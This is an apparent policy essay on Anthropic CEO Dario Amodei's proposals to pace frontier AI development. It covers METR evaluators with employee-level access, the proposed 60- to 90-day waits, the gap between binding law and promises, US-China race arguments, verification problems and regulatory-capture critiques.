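His plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step let outsiders watch the company without slowing it down, and that every measure in the plan that would slow it depended on someone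 else.

Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

By the end of November Anthropic had delayed training its next model and adopted its 14-day rule, which partly answers Infobae's objection. Amodei's second essay asked Congress for much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the main elements:

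- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government authority to block a model that is unsafe
- evaluators inside the companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build a better one
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance any further

OpenAI proposed a way to measure the pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, it published figures showing how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A shared measure would help rivals see whether anyone was speeding up. But this one would miss gains from later stages of training, and a company could improve more slowly on it while progressing faster elsewhere.

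Other developers had not visibly slowed down. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's plan. This doesn't prove that pacing has failed, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits. Google would behave the same way at this stage whether it meant to race forever or to slow down once it caught up.

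### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can black out narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly question what it removes.

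Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Its other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish anything.

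Amodei compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work alongside a bank's staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably stop inviting it.

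Still, the arrangement has already produced information that rivals could use. OpenAI, Google and everyone else learned from METR's November assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic removed much of the evidence, but a rival deciding whether to keep to an agreement needs to know the pace of progress more than the methods behind it. An evaluator could report that a company was keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how its models work.

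A limit on pace would be hard to enforce because the measurements are imprecise. METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which is too wide to show whether a limit of, say, twice that pace had been broken. A waiting period is much easier to check. Evaluators would need to know when training ended and what staff used the model for afterwards, and company records should contain both. Anthropic could still get around the rule by making many small updates, none of which clearly advanced the frontier, or by training an older model on the new one's answers.

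### What is law and what is only a promise

At the beginning of December 2026, very little of this was binding.

| Measure | Status | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting critical safety incidents under California's Senate Bill 53 | Law | Frontier developers |
| Internal controls and outside auditors under the White House Accord | Promise with no penalties | Six companies |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Promise, partly kept | Anthropic and OpenAI |
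| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Company rule | Anthropic |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposal to Congress | Nobody |
| Government authority to block unsafe models | Proposal to Congress | Nobody |
| Antitrust waiver for companies that agree on limits | Proposal | Nobody |
| Shared measure of pre-training progress | Proposal by OpenAI | Nobody |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Bill by Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Nobody |

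President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on basic safety reporting soon after taking office in 2025 (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026). The Accord partly fills the gap, but its wording is loose. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which a company could satisfy with an auditor who saw far less than METR does.

Laws can also be weak. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with Senate Bill 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to write a requirement that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

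The 60- to 90-day wait would change the companies' incentives more than the existing promises do. Secret progress is valuable partly because a developer can use a hidden model to build the next one. If every developer had to wait, each would gain less from a secret lead. Amodei's proposal would also let an agency extend the wait, so the government could stop a particular model from speeding up research without halting all development.

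### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

The American government's main objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter", and Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Trump also called fear of AI a hoax. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying the country had to accept that moving too slowly on military AI was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

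Hegseth's statement is some of the clearest evidence for the second link in the argument. Companies rarely admit that they would accept a less controllable system to get it sooner. Hegseth presented accepting that tradeoff as policy, and justified it by national advantage, not profit.

China didn't welcome Amodei's plan either. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping said the plan came from a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

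The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China and stronger measures against unauthorised distillation. He is therefore asking the United States to widen its lead while slowing down, so the Chinese government could reasonably doubt that the slowdown was for everyone's benefit. His answer is that having a lead makes it possible to be cautious.

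A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, suggests how a joint slowdown could fail. In its model of two rivals, the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. This pattern ends if the follower comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, but not if its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, giving China evidence about accidents might improve safety more than export controls would. Agreement also becomes harder in the model as the winner's expected advantage grows, so leaders who say that the winner takes everything make restraint less likely.

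The United States and China have at least started talking. Around Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. The United States also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. A hotline could give both sides the same evidence about how AI systems fail, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops them.

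### Could either side check a limit?

One of Amodei's most ambitious ideas for China is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and calls just at the edge of the possible. The New Indian Express doubts the comparison because satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

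Evaluators inside companies could see the difference, but neither country is likely to give the other's inspectors the access that METR has. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes an international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Under this proposal, the United Nations would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors. China might accept such a body more readily than an American one, but the body would still need access to secret laboratories.

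A modest American slowdown doesn't have to wait for that. In the earlier example, where a new model raised researchers' speed by a third, a wait of 60 to 90 days set research back by 15 to 23 days. With two such models a year and no slowdown in China, a six-month American lead would last roughly four to six years. If each model doubled researchers' speed and four arrived every year, the lead would last only 12 to 18 months. The government's argument is therefore much weaker against a short wait for each new model than against a long pause or a slowdown during very fast progress.

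### Is there a race to win?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think the idea of a race with China is a mistake because a race has a finish line and they see none in AI. A country could turn a temporary military lead into a permanent one only by conquering or crippling its rival, and they argue that a government with that aim should say so openly.

They also argue that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept its methods private. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models through more than 16 million exchanges.

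If that is how followers keep up, then an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. This effect would weaken in a long pause, because a follower that has caught up can carry on with its own research. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some technologies don't leak easily. The makers of the most advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades.

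Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for them. If a small lead in AI sped up research, and faster research widened the lead, being first could matter enormously. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up, and think China may be better placed than American companies to overcome some of those shortages. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback loop can't yet sustain its own acceleration, which supports their view for now, but the loop appears to be getting stronger.

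Even if Arbel and Tokson are right about the prize, believing in the race can still do harm. They warn that each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, which then invests more. Their essay is better evidence that the race is unnecessary than that it isn't happening. It also gives governments a way to leave the race, because a country surrenders nothing when it stops trying to win a contest that has no finish line.

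### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it and shapes it for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, applies this argument to Amodei's plan in Freedom Bunker's article. He says that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and use them to shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

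The objection fits some parts of the plan better than others. Measures against distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue from cheaper imitators, whether or not they improved safety. But a compulsory wait would restrict Anthropic at least as much as a start-up with no frontier model. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and says that obeying AI legislation shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Trump complained that regulation would bankrupt the industry, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same rules would enrich it.

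AI companies could still capture the agency that regulates them later. If the only people qualified to judge frontier models have worked at the companies or hope to, the agency may come to adopt the companies' view of safety. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by paying evaluators from public funds and letting the government choose them.

A company that publishes its models' weights can promise not to use a new model for research for 90 days, but it can't stop others who download the model from doing so. The rule would have to exempt open models or keep their developers from publishing until the wait was over. An exemption for models behind the frontier would cover most open models today, since they trail by about four months. But if the frontier slowed down, open models would catch up and lose the exemption. That may be the right result for a model that could break into real companies' systems,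 but it would hurt researchers and small firms that rely on free models.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to slow down, and for good reasons. Rivals who agree to delay new products usually harm their customers, and Gan's common rule gives no weight to customers. Amodei wants the government to issue waivers that would let companies coordinate on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Unless somebody supervised the talks, a waiver could let companies agree on far more than safety.

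Companies may not need to negotiate a pace. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which companies pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Rivals would agree on the tests instead of on how fast to go. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies make no agreement, because each responds to what it sees the other do. A law that set the same wait for everyone would also remove the need to negotiate, since the companies would be obeying Congress instead of an agreement with each other.

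Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and argues that slowing its development isn't enough. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from rivalry, which an agreement could remove, rather than from the benefits he expects, which would tempt him even without a rival.
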